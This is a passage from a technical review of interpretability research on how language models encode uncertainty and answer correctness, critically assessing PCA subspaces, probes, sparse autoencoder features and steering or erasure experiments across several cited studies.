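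Averages can still miss a real difference. Suppose the certain prompts score near 0, while ambiguous questions score near 3 and questions about invented people score near −3. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of uncertain prompt, the uncertain prompts also average about 0, and no single threshold on the signed score separates the two groups. Plotting the scores separately for each kind of uncertain prompt would show the difference.

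### Why a single component need not mean anything

A subspace has many possible sets of axes. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, the columns of $V_kR$ span the same subspace as those of $V_k$, and a prompt's coordinates change from $z$ to $R^\top z$. Their length stays the same:

$$\lVert R^\top z\rVert^2 = z^\top R R^\top z = \lVert z\rVert^2$$

For example, a prompt at (3, 4) is 5 units from the centre. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to (4.95, 0.71) but not its distance from the centre. Logistic regression can also make the same predictions after a rotation, because its weights can rotate with the axes. A high AUC for the subspace is therefore not evidence that its individual axes mean anything. PCA chooses the axes by variance, which depends on the prompts in the contrast set.

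PCA components are also always at right angles, but the directions for different kinds of uncertainty may not be. Suppose ambiguity shifts activations by 1 along (1, 0) and missing knowledge shifts them by 1 along (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. With equal numbers of pairs of each kind and no other variation, uncentred PCA on the pair differences gives the components (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first component is what the two kinds of uncertainty have in common and the second is the contrast between them, so neither matches ambiguity or missing knowledge.

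The result also depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the first component is 27 degrees from the ambiguity direction. If 80% of the pairs are ambiguous, the angle falls to 7 degrees, and a researcher might call it an ambiguity component although the model hasn't changed. Components with nearly equal variances can also rotate from one sample of prompts to the next. Before naming a component, a researcher should check that it reappears with new prompts and a different mix.

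### One uncertainty or several

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained separate linear probes on 16 question sets to predict whether the model answered correctly. The sets covered facts, common sense, school science, maths, lists and program code. For Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on GSM8K to 76% on TriviaQA and several other factual sets, compared with 50% for guessing.

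Most probes worked on their own question set but were close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the cosines between probes at layer 22 were close to zero. The exceptions were sets on similar topics. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, probes from three sets of maths word problems each helped predict correctness on the other two, and probes from some factual sets transferred similarly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty.

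The low cosines are weak evidence for this, because sampling error alone can make two estimates of the same direction nearly orthogonal. The failed transfer is stronger evidence, since two noisy estimates of the same direction should each work on the other's questions. But the labels mark whether answers are correct, and answers to different tasks can be wrong for different reasons. A model may fail to recall a birth year, make a mistake in a multiplication or misread a program's specification. Separate directions for these errors don't imply separate kinds of uncertainty. Some of the probes may also reflect peculiarities of their question sets, as the narrower directions in *No Answer Needed* probably do.

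Cohen and colleagues also argue that extra training can merge the types and make correctness easier to predict, but their results give this mixed support. Instruction tuning raised average prediction accuracy across the 16 sets from 69% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 72% for Qwen3-14B. Training Mistral-7B to use a special "I don't know" token lowered it from 69% to 67%.

Braun and colleagues tested kinds of uncertainty more directly by changing one detail in otherwise identical questions. In one ambiguous question, a morning van and an evening van have different capacities, and "it" is loaded to three quarters. The clear version names the van. In other pairs, one version omits a needed number or includes two documents that disagree. Each kind of uncertainty had twelve pairs, and none of the prompts used words about uncertainty. In Qwen3.5, the pairwise cosines between the mean activation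 differences for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65.

These directions overlap so much that their average would have a cosine of about 0.85 with each of them. A single direction could therefore detect all three defects, although it couldn't distinguish between them. The result comes from one model and few pairs, and from activations recorded after the reasoning, when the model may already have found the problem. It is compatible with the near-orthogonal probes of Cohen and colleagues, because defects in a question may share a direction even if errors on different tasks don't.

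### Uncertainty and correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated uncertainty from correctness by sorting questions on both. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answers. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

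They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and compared each feature's activity with a baseline of confident, correct answers. A feature tracked uncertainty if it was more active than the baseline when the model was uncertain but right, and incorrectness if it was more active when the model was confident but wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features tracked only uncertainty, 255 only incorrectness and 102 both.

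The exact counts mean little because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Both comparisons also use the confident, correct answers as their reference, so a feature that was weak on those questions by chance could pass both tests. When the researchers instead divided the questions at the median entropy, only 39% of the uncertainty-only features and 7.5% of the incorrectness-only features stayed in their category. Most of the incorrectness-only features moved into the group that tracks both, so the evidence for a separate population of incorrectness features is weak.

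An experiment that removed features from the activations gives better evidence that a model can become much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Patel and colleagues set 55 of the 102 shared features to zero, choosing those that lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when removed individually. On new questions, average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. When they selected features by entropy alone, entropy fell by nearly the same amount, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 percentage points.

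Features that track both properties help predict errors. A classifier using only three of them, from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.787. Patel and colleagues used it to limit the model to questions with a predicted chance of success of at least 60%. The model then answered 53% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Output entropy predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUC of 0.805, so abstaining on high-entropy questions would probably work about as well. Patel and colleagues compare their rule only with giving the model an "I don't know" option, which it chose for 9% of the questions, raising accuracy to 64%.

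One can test a PCA direction on the same four groups of questions. If the direction tracks uncertainty, the score along it should be higher for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones. If confident wrong answers also score higher than confident right ones, the direction carries information about errors that the output probabilities lack. A contrast set built from right and wrong answers mixes these two effects.

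### Difficulty

Questions that are hard for models are also hard for people, so a direction could track general difficulty without reflecting what a particular model knows. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty features may do this.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* that activations contain information about human uncertainty. They studied 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier study. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy of people's choices among four answers, which is high when people disagree. At each layer, they fit a linear regression to predict this entropy from the activation at the last prompt token, then tested it on held-out questions.

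For Gemma 2 9B, the regression's predictions from the best layer's activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with human uncertainty, while the best measure based on output probabilities reached 0.32. The comparison is biased towards the activations because only the regression was trained on human answers. The two figures also use different kinds of correlation. Even so, a correlation of about 0.6 means that a linear readout can recover much of how far a question divides people.

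That could be enough to make a difficulty direction look like an uncertainty direction. If a score has a correlation of 0.6 with human uncertainty, and human uncertainty has a correlation of 0.6 with a model's errors, the score will have a correlation of 0.36 with those errors even if it contains no other information about the model. To rule this out, a researcher could compare two models on questions that only one of them answers correctly, including some that each model gets right. A direction that tracks difficulty would rank these questions similarly in both models, while one that tracks what each model knows would rank them in opposite orders.

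### Refusal and hedging

Chat models decline both harmful requests and questions they can't answer, and the replies can look alike. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan computed a mean difference for each behaviour and compared the two directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their cosine averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. At the layers with the strongest safety direction, it was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A cosine of 0.183 is well above what random directions would give, but it means only about 3% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. A direction found from questions the model can't answer is therefore unlikely to be the safety-refusal direction.

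The direction could still represent declining to answer, whatever the reason for doubt. This is a real possibility for the directions Lavi and colleagues found, because they selected them by their effect on the reply "unanswerable". If a direction only anticipated the reply, unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway should score like answerable ones. But on RepLiQA, their direction for Gemma-3 identified unanswerable questions much better than the model's own replies did, so it contained information that the replies didn't express.

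### Naming the axes first

PCA finds directions and leaves the researcher to work out what they mean. Braun and colleagues start with the meanings. Their U-Space has four axes, for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and they build it from vocabulary:

1. Take 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists, and use a text encoder to sort both lists into the four categories. "Unclear" goes under ambiguity, for example, and "contradictory" under conflicting evidence.
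2. For each word $a$ that is a single token, compute a direction at the chosen layer:

$$g_a = \bar J^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_U^\top e_a$$

3. In each category, average the uncertainty directions and the certainty directions separately, after scaling every vector to length 1. Subtract the certainty average from the uncertainty average and scale the result to length 1 again.
4. Put the four resulting directions into a matrix $B$ and turn them until they are at right angles, using $U = B(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$.

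Here $e_a$ picks out the word $a$, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every token, and $\gamma$ rescales the activation just before that step. The matrix $\bar J$ describes how a small change at this layer affects the final layer, averaged over many ordinary texts. So $g_a$ is roughly the direction in which a small change most raises the score of $a$. This part of the method, called the J-lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues.

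Making the directions orthogonal makes their names less exact. If every pair of category directions had a cosine of 0.6, each final axis would have a cosine of 0.89 with the original direction defined by its words. An activation along the original ambiguity direction would also have a cosine of 0.26 with each of the other three axes.

To get a score, Braun and colleagues project the activation onto the four axes, rescale the coordinates to a total length of 1 and multiply them by 2. They then apply the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which turns negative numbers into small positive ones, and take the length of the result. Four equal positive coordinates give 2.63 and four equal negative ones give 0.63. The score therefore depends on the coordinates' signs, which a plain length would ignore, and it would change if someone rotated the axes. Because of the rescaling, it depends only on the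 activation's direction within the subspace, not on its length there.

Constructing the direction doesn't require labelled answers. Braun and colleagues also fixed the layer in advance, at two thirds of each model's depth, so they couldn't choose a layer based on its AUC.

### Answer length

For the main test, Braun and colleagues multiplied the alignment score at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning, and measured how well the product predicted wrong answers. The simplest predictor they compared it with was the number of tokens the model had written, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Across the four benchmarks, the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

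To control for answer length, they divided the answers into ten groups by length and computed the AUC within each group, where length can have little effect on the score. The values in the table are averages over three models and four benchmarks.

| Score | AUC | AUC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average output entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Feature-Gaps, a PCA direction fitted with labels | 0.688 | 0.633 |
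| U-Space alignment alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| U-Space alignment times entropy | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Without a control for answer length, the full U-Space score was only 0.025 better than the token count, and for Magistral Small it was worse, at 0.657 against 0.678. Adding entropy barely improved the alignment score. Among answers of similar length, the token count's score fell almost to chance, and the full U-Space score was highest in all three models. The alignment score alone fell by 0.041, so part of its success came from length.

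Comparing only answers of equal length may be too strict a control. A model may reason for longer when it is unsure, and in that case the control removes real information about uncertainty along with the confound. The lower figures show what a score adds beyond length, not how well it measures uncertainty overall.

In a separate test, Braun and colleagues lengthened the reasoning without changing the question or answer. For 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, they filled Gemma 4's reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting and kept only the lengths at which the model still preferred the same answer. Average entropy fell towards the low entropy of the counting, which is predictable. The alignment score changed modestly and then levelled off, so the score doesn't simply measure the length of the reasoning.

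A projection score from the last prompt token is computed before the model writes its answer, so the answer's length can't directly affect it. The score may still predict that length, because the activation can reflect whether a question calls for one word or a long derivation. Researchers who test such a score against correctness should therefore also report its AUC among answers of similar length.

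Feature-Gaps is the closest of these methods to PCA-based subspace analysis. It runs the same answer through the model after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, subtracts the activations and projects the difference onto a PCA direction. It uses labelled answers to choose the direction's layer and sign. Its average AUC fell on benchmarks other than the one used for fitting, from 0.739 to 0.701 for Gemma 4, from 0.667 to 0.633 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.652 to 0.547 for Magistral. The mean difference between wrong and right answers did better in every case. But the two methods use different contrasts, so the gap between them isn't due to PCA alone.

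### What the names presuppose

If the axes are named in advance, a researcher can't mistake a topic component for uncertainty and then invent an interpretation for it. The words also fix each axis's sign and make its name testable. Braun and colleagues tested the names using the matched questions about vans and documents. They took the mean difference for each category and found the vocabulary items whose J-lens directions were closest to it. Among 248,320 items, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth for ambiguity, and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. Random directions gave no interpretable words.

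The alignment score also doesn't depend on the model writing words of doubt. In 77% of Gemma 4's answers, the reasoning contained none of the listed uncertainty words. Among answers of similar length, the full score had an AUC of 0.686 in this subset and 0.684 overall.

The method assumes that a model's uncertainty lies along the directions of words for uncertainty, and that four categories based on English vocabulary are the right ones. It would miss any uncertainty that the model encodes in a way unrelated to those words. It may also respond to uncertainty that the text describes, rather than the model's own. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, Qwen3.5 answered that Shakespeare never specifies this, and the activation at "specifies" pointed mostly towards incompleteness. But the model may have been quite sure of its answer. The play leaves the detail out, and an axis built from words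 such as "unknown" could respond to that omission as readily as to a gap in the model's knowledge.

Braun and colleagues take their steering examples as causal evidence that the axes represent more than vocabulary. They changed Qwen3.5's activations in 23 of its 64 layers by

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

where $u$ is one of the four axes and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. In some examples they changed the activations for the prompt, and in others those for 50 tokens in the middle of the reasoning. They report that the model hesitated and lost confidence, even on simple questions. The evidence consists of individual examples, without counts over many prompts or a comparison with random directions. The changes were also large. At $\lambda = 0.08$, 23 additions in the same direction come to about 1.8 times the length of the activation.

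The way the axes were built could explain much of this effect. An axis made from "unclear" and "confusing" points roughly in the direction that makes those words more likely, so adding it should produce doubtful wording whether or not the model uses the axis to track its own uncertainty. A more demanding test would check whether the steered model withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones.

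## What happens when the direction is changed

A direction can separate uncertain prompts from certain ones perfectly even if the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 for uncertain prompts and 0 for certain ones, and the model declines to answer when the second number is above 0.5. The first number has an AUC of 1 as an uncertainty score, but changing it has no effect on the reply. To find out which number matters, a researcher has to change each one while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

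### Three ways to change an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the model declines more often when $\alpha$ is positive, moving along $v$ is sufficient to cause that behaviour, though other mechanisms may also cause it.

Erasure sets every prompt's position in the subspace to the average:

$$h' = h - V_kV_k^\top(h-\bar h)$$

If the model stops declining questions it can't answer after the subspace is removed from its activations, that behaviour depends on the subspace. A weaker test checks only whether a new classifier can still predict the label from the changed activations. This shows whether the subspace is needed to predict the label, not whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

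Swapping gives prompt $a$ the coordinates of prompt $b$ within the subspace and leaves the rest of its activation alone:

$$h_a' = h_a + V_kV_k^\top(h_b-h_a)$$

For example, $a$ could be "Who was the president in 1989?" and $b$ could be "Who was the president of Russia in 1989?" If the model now treats $a$ as a clear question, those $k$ dimensions are enough to produce the effect, and repeating the test with smaller values of $k$ shows how few are needed.

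Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so these tests need controls. One is to add random directions of the same length. This is a weak control because activations vary little along most of them. A topic component from the same PCA, scaled to the same length, would be stricter. Another control is to try several strengths, because a real effect should grow with $\alpha$ and reverse when $\alpha$ changes sign. A third is to test unrelated tasks, such as easy sums, to see whether the change damages the model in general.

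### Steering the wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls hedging. They had a language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed, and called a question uncertain if its answers hedged a lot. The direction was the difference in mean activations between uncertain and certain questions, measured at the last token of the question. Adding it at all token positions made three models hedge more in their answers, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets.

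They then used the direction to reduce confident errors. Their method steers an answer only when its semantic entropy is high compared with the doubt it expresses, and the size of that gap determines how strongly it steers. The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions, before and after steering. Nearly all wrong answers were confident before steering, so the first two columns start from the same figure.

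| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

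Confident errors and right answers both fell in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose by 8.8 points, which equals the 6.7-point fall in wrong answers plus the 2.1-point fall in right ones. The rest of the drop in confident errors came from the model hedging answers that were still wrong, which is useful to someone reading them.

Steering with random vectors also reduced confident errors, so part of the effect was not specific to the hedging direction. On the question set NQ-Open, steering Llama-3.1-8B with the hedging direction reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors reduced them to 35.2%. On TriviaQA, the hedging direction reduced them from 23.3% to 19.0%, and random vectors reduced them to 20.1%, which is about three quarters of the same improvement.

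### Steering the decision to answer

Besides hedging, a model may use its confidence to decide whether to answer at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for declining. They compared two sets of 25 questions, one where the best answer was much more probable than declining and one where the margin was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the sets didn't differ in correctness. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations, scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by up to 2 and added it at one layer at a time.

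On 500 other questions, the model declined 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Between these two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers were right, twice the rate expected from guessing. The model had been declining many questions it could answer, so steering could make it answer more often without adding knowledge.

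It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by the margin between answering and declining, so the direction might represent a preference for declining. In their mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, a shift of probability from declining to the real answers accounts for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how confidence determines the choice accounts for 26.2%. But the model picks the most probable option, so moving probability away from "decline" is almost the same as declining less often. A better test would be to find the direction using questions without the option to decline, then apply it to questions with that option.

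*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* takes directions associated with uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions and applies them to two other tasks, stating a confidence level and deciding whether to delegate the question. The directions transferred across question sets and tasks, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Erasing them had weaker and more selective effects, so the paper describes them as sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary".

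Redundancy can produce this pattern. If a model declines whenever either of two signals is high, raising one is enough to make it decline, but after one is erased the other can still make it decline. Aaliyan found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On held-out prompts, a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy which questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer, yet erasing the corresponding direction had little effect on whether the model declined them. Erasure can work in that model, since removing the safety-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%.

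### Steering the error rate

Cho and colleagues steered along a correctness direction rather than an uncertainty direction. They found the direction using 200 TruthfulQA questions. To test it on the other 617, they added it at every token position in one layer, with strengths from −5 to 5. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at 5, a total shift of 9.1 points from −5 to 5.

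The next table gives the total shift in percentage points for six models. A positive number means the model made fewer errors at 5 than at −5.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Random direction, made orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
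| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The last two columns are nearly the same control, because Cho and colleagues made the second random direction by removing from the first its component along the correctness direction, and that component is tiny in thousands of dimensions. Each model therefore has roughly one random direction for comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, that direction had a larger effect than the learned one, with the opposite sign. But the learned direction reduced errors more than the random one in all six models, which would happen by chance once in 64 times.

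The scoring is a bigger concern, because a change in phrasing could look like a change in accuracy. An answer counted as right if it shared more words with the reference list of right answers than with the list of wrong ones. In a separate test on 300 answers from Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues found that this kind of scoring often gave different results from a language model used as a judge.

### Twelve hedged answers

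The best-known causal claim for the PCA method comes from Alieksieienko's classifier preprint and concerns the first component of the hallucination subspace, not the uncertainty subspace. Adding that component to Llama-3.1-8B's activations with $\alpha = 10$ turned all 12 hedged answers into confident hallucinations and did not worsen the answers to any of the 12 factual prompts. A second run gave the same result.

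If steering flipped only half of such answers, all 12 would flip in about one of every 4,096 experiments, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But with only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 74% to 100%, and the interval for damage to factual prompts runs from 0% to 26%. Both intervals assume that the 12 prompts are a random sample of the prompts one cares about. Repeating the run on the same prompts checks the code but adds no new cases.

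The result also needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because a strong push in any direction might remove hedges. Even an effect specific to this direction would be little evidence about whether the model's answers are true. If the model doesn't know the answer, removing "I'm not sure, but" from a wrong guess produces a confident hallucination.

### Erasing and swapping correctness

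Cho and colleagues also erased the correctness direction from saved activations with RLACE, a method that learns which projection best removes a label. In five models, the AUC of correctness detection fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection.

Removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, makes the two averages equal. It is then close to a mathematical certainty that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't do better than a constant guess. The classifier's failure confirms that the erasure worked, but it doesn't show whether the model's own answers would change.

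A second method trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still about 0.6 in two GPT-2 models and 0.72 to 0.75 in three larger models. The two results are compatible because a probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference. In the three-axis example with a mean difference of (2, 1, 0), the best linear probe points almost entirely along the uncertainty axis. Removing its direction leaves a gap of 0.89 between the means, mostly on the topic axis, and an AUC of 0.58.

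Cho and colleagues ran the swapping test with distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace instead of taking it from PCA. They searched for $k$ dimensions that flip the prediction when swapped between a right and a wrong answer. The AUC was highest with one to five dimensions in all five models, and they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

The evidence for that number is weak. A single dimension came within 0.011 of the best AUC in every model, which is less than the usual variation between test groups, so the results fit a one-dimensional signal just as well. The swaps were also made in saved activations, so they flipped a classifier's prediction, not the language model's answer. If that classifier is linear, it depends on only one direction, and swapping the position along that direction is bound to flip its prediction. Finding out how many dimensions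 the language model uses would require swapping them while it runs and checking its answer.

### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked in *Detection Without Correction* whether a direction that detects wrong answers can also correct them. They ran seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA and saved the activations at the last prompt token and the first few answer tokens. They kept enough principal components to cover 95% of the variance, which took between 97 and 184. Within that subspace, they computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, and added it to the activations at the last prompt token in one layer. They tried six strengths, from −3 to 3 standard deviations.

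Changing the direction corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that a change at one token and one layer may be too limited to have an effect. The direction was also a weak detector of errors, with the best probe AUCs ranging from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability of the generated answer predicted errors better.

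A correction rate of exactly 0% is suspicious, though. The rate was also 0% when the models chose their words by random sampling, which should by itself turn a few wrong answers into right ones. The steering or the scoring may be faulty. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed at all, and they don't compare their direction with random ones. They could check the code by steering along a direction already known to change a model's replies. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. For example, the probe's disadvantage in Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 in the abstract and 0.101 in the results.

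*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a less extreme null result, which is easier to believe. It steered models on 1,273 medical questions along one- and three-dimensional subspaces found by probes. The test score changed by −0.5 to 1.8 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The highest upper limit was 4.4 points, which leaves room for only a small benefit.

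### How detection and correction come apart

A direction may record a state without driving the answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled or restored parts of several models and measured the effect on accuracy and on a probe's estimate of confidence. The two largely responded to the same interventions, which suggests that the same parts of a model produce both the answer and the signal the probe detects. If the answer and the signal are linked only by this common cause, changing the signal afterwards won't change the answer.

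The direction that detects a state may also differ from the one that changes behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely increased how often the model declined questions about invented names. Steering along a refusal direction did make the model decline them, although that direction was a weak detector. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. According to the paper, steering along the detection direction mainly strengthens a mechanism that copies the name into the answer, which makes fabrication worse.

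Turning the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. The turned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, but its similarity to the refusal direction rose to about 0.4. A small component can therefore account for most of a steering effect, so a successful steering test doesn't show that the model uses the whole direction.

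Steering can also change the confidence a model expresses without changing its knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, interventions on Llama-3.1-8B altered stated confidence but largely preserved the accuracy of the answers. The examples of U-Space steering, in which a model began to hesitate over simple questions, are consistent with this.

Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. It adds the same vector to the model's activations for every question, and the researcher fixes that vector before seeing the question. The vector therefore can't contain both the name of a town's mayor in 1931 and the birthplace of an obscure painter. When the model doesn't know the answer, moving its activation towards "certain" can only produce a more confident guess.

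Steering can correct an error when the model has learned the right answer but something else makes a wrong one more likely. This is probably common with TruthfulQA's misconceptions, while errors on TriviaQA more often involve a fact the model can't recall. That difference may partly explain why Cho and colleagues found a small improvement and Roy and colleagues found none. A researcher could test this by comparing the effect of steering on questions the model sometimes answers correctly when sampled repeatedly with its effect on questions the model never gets right.
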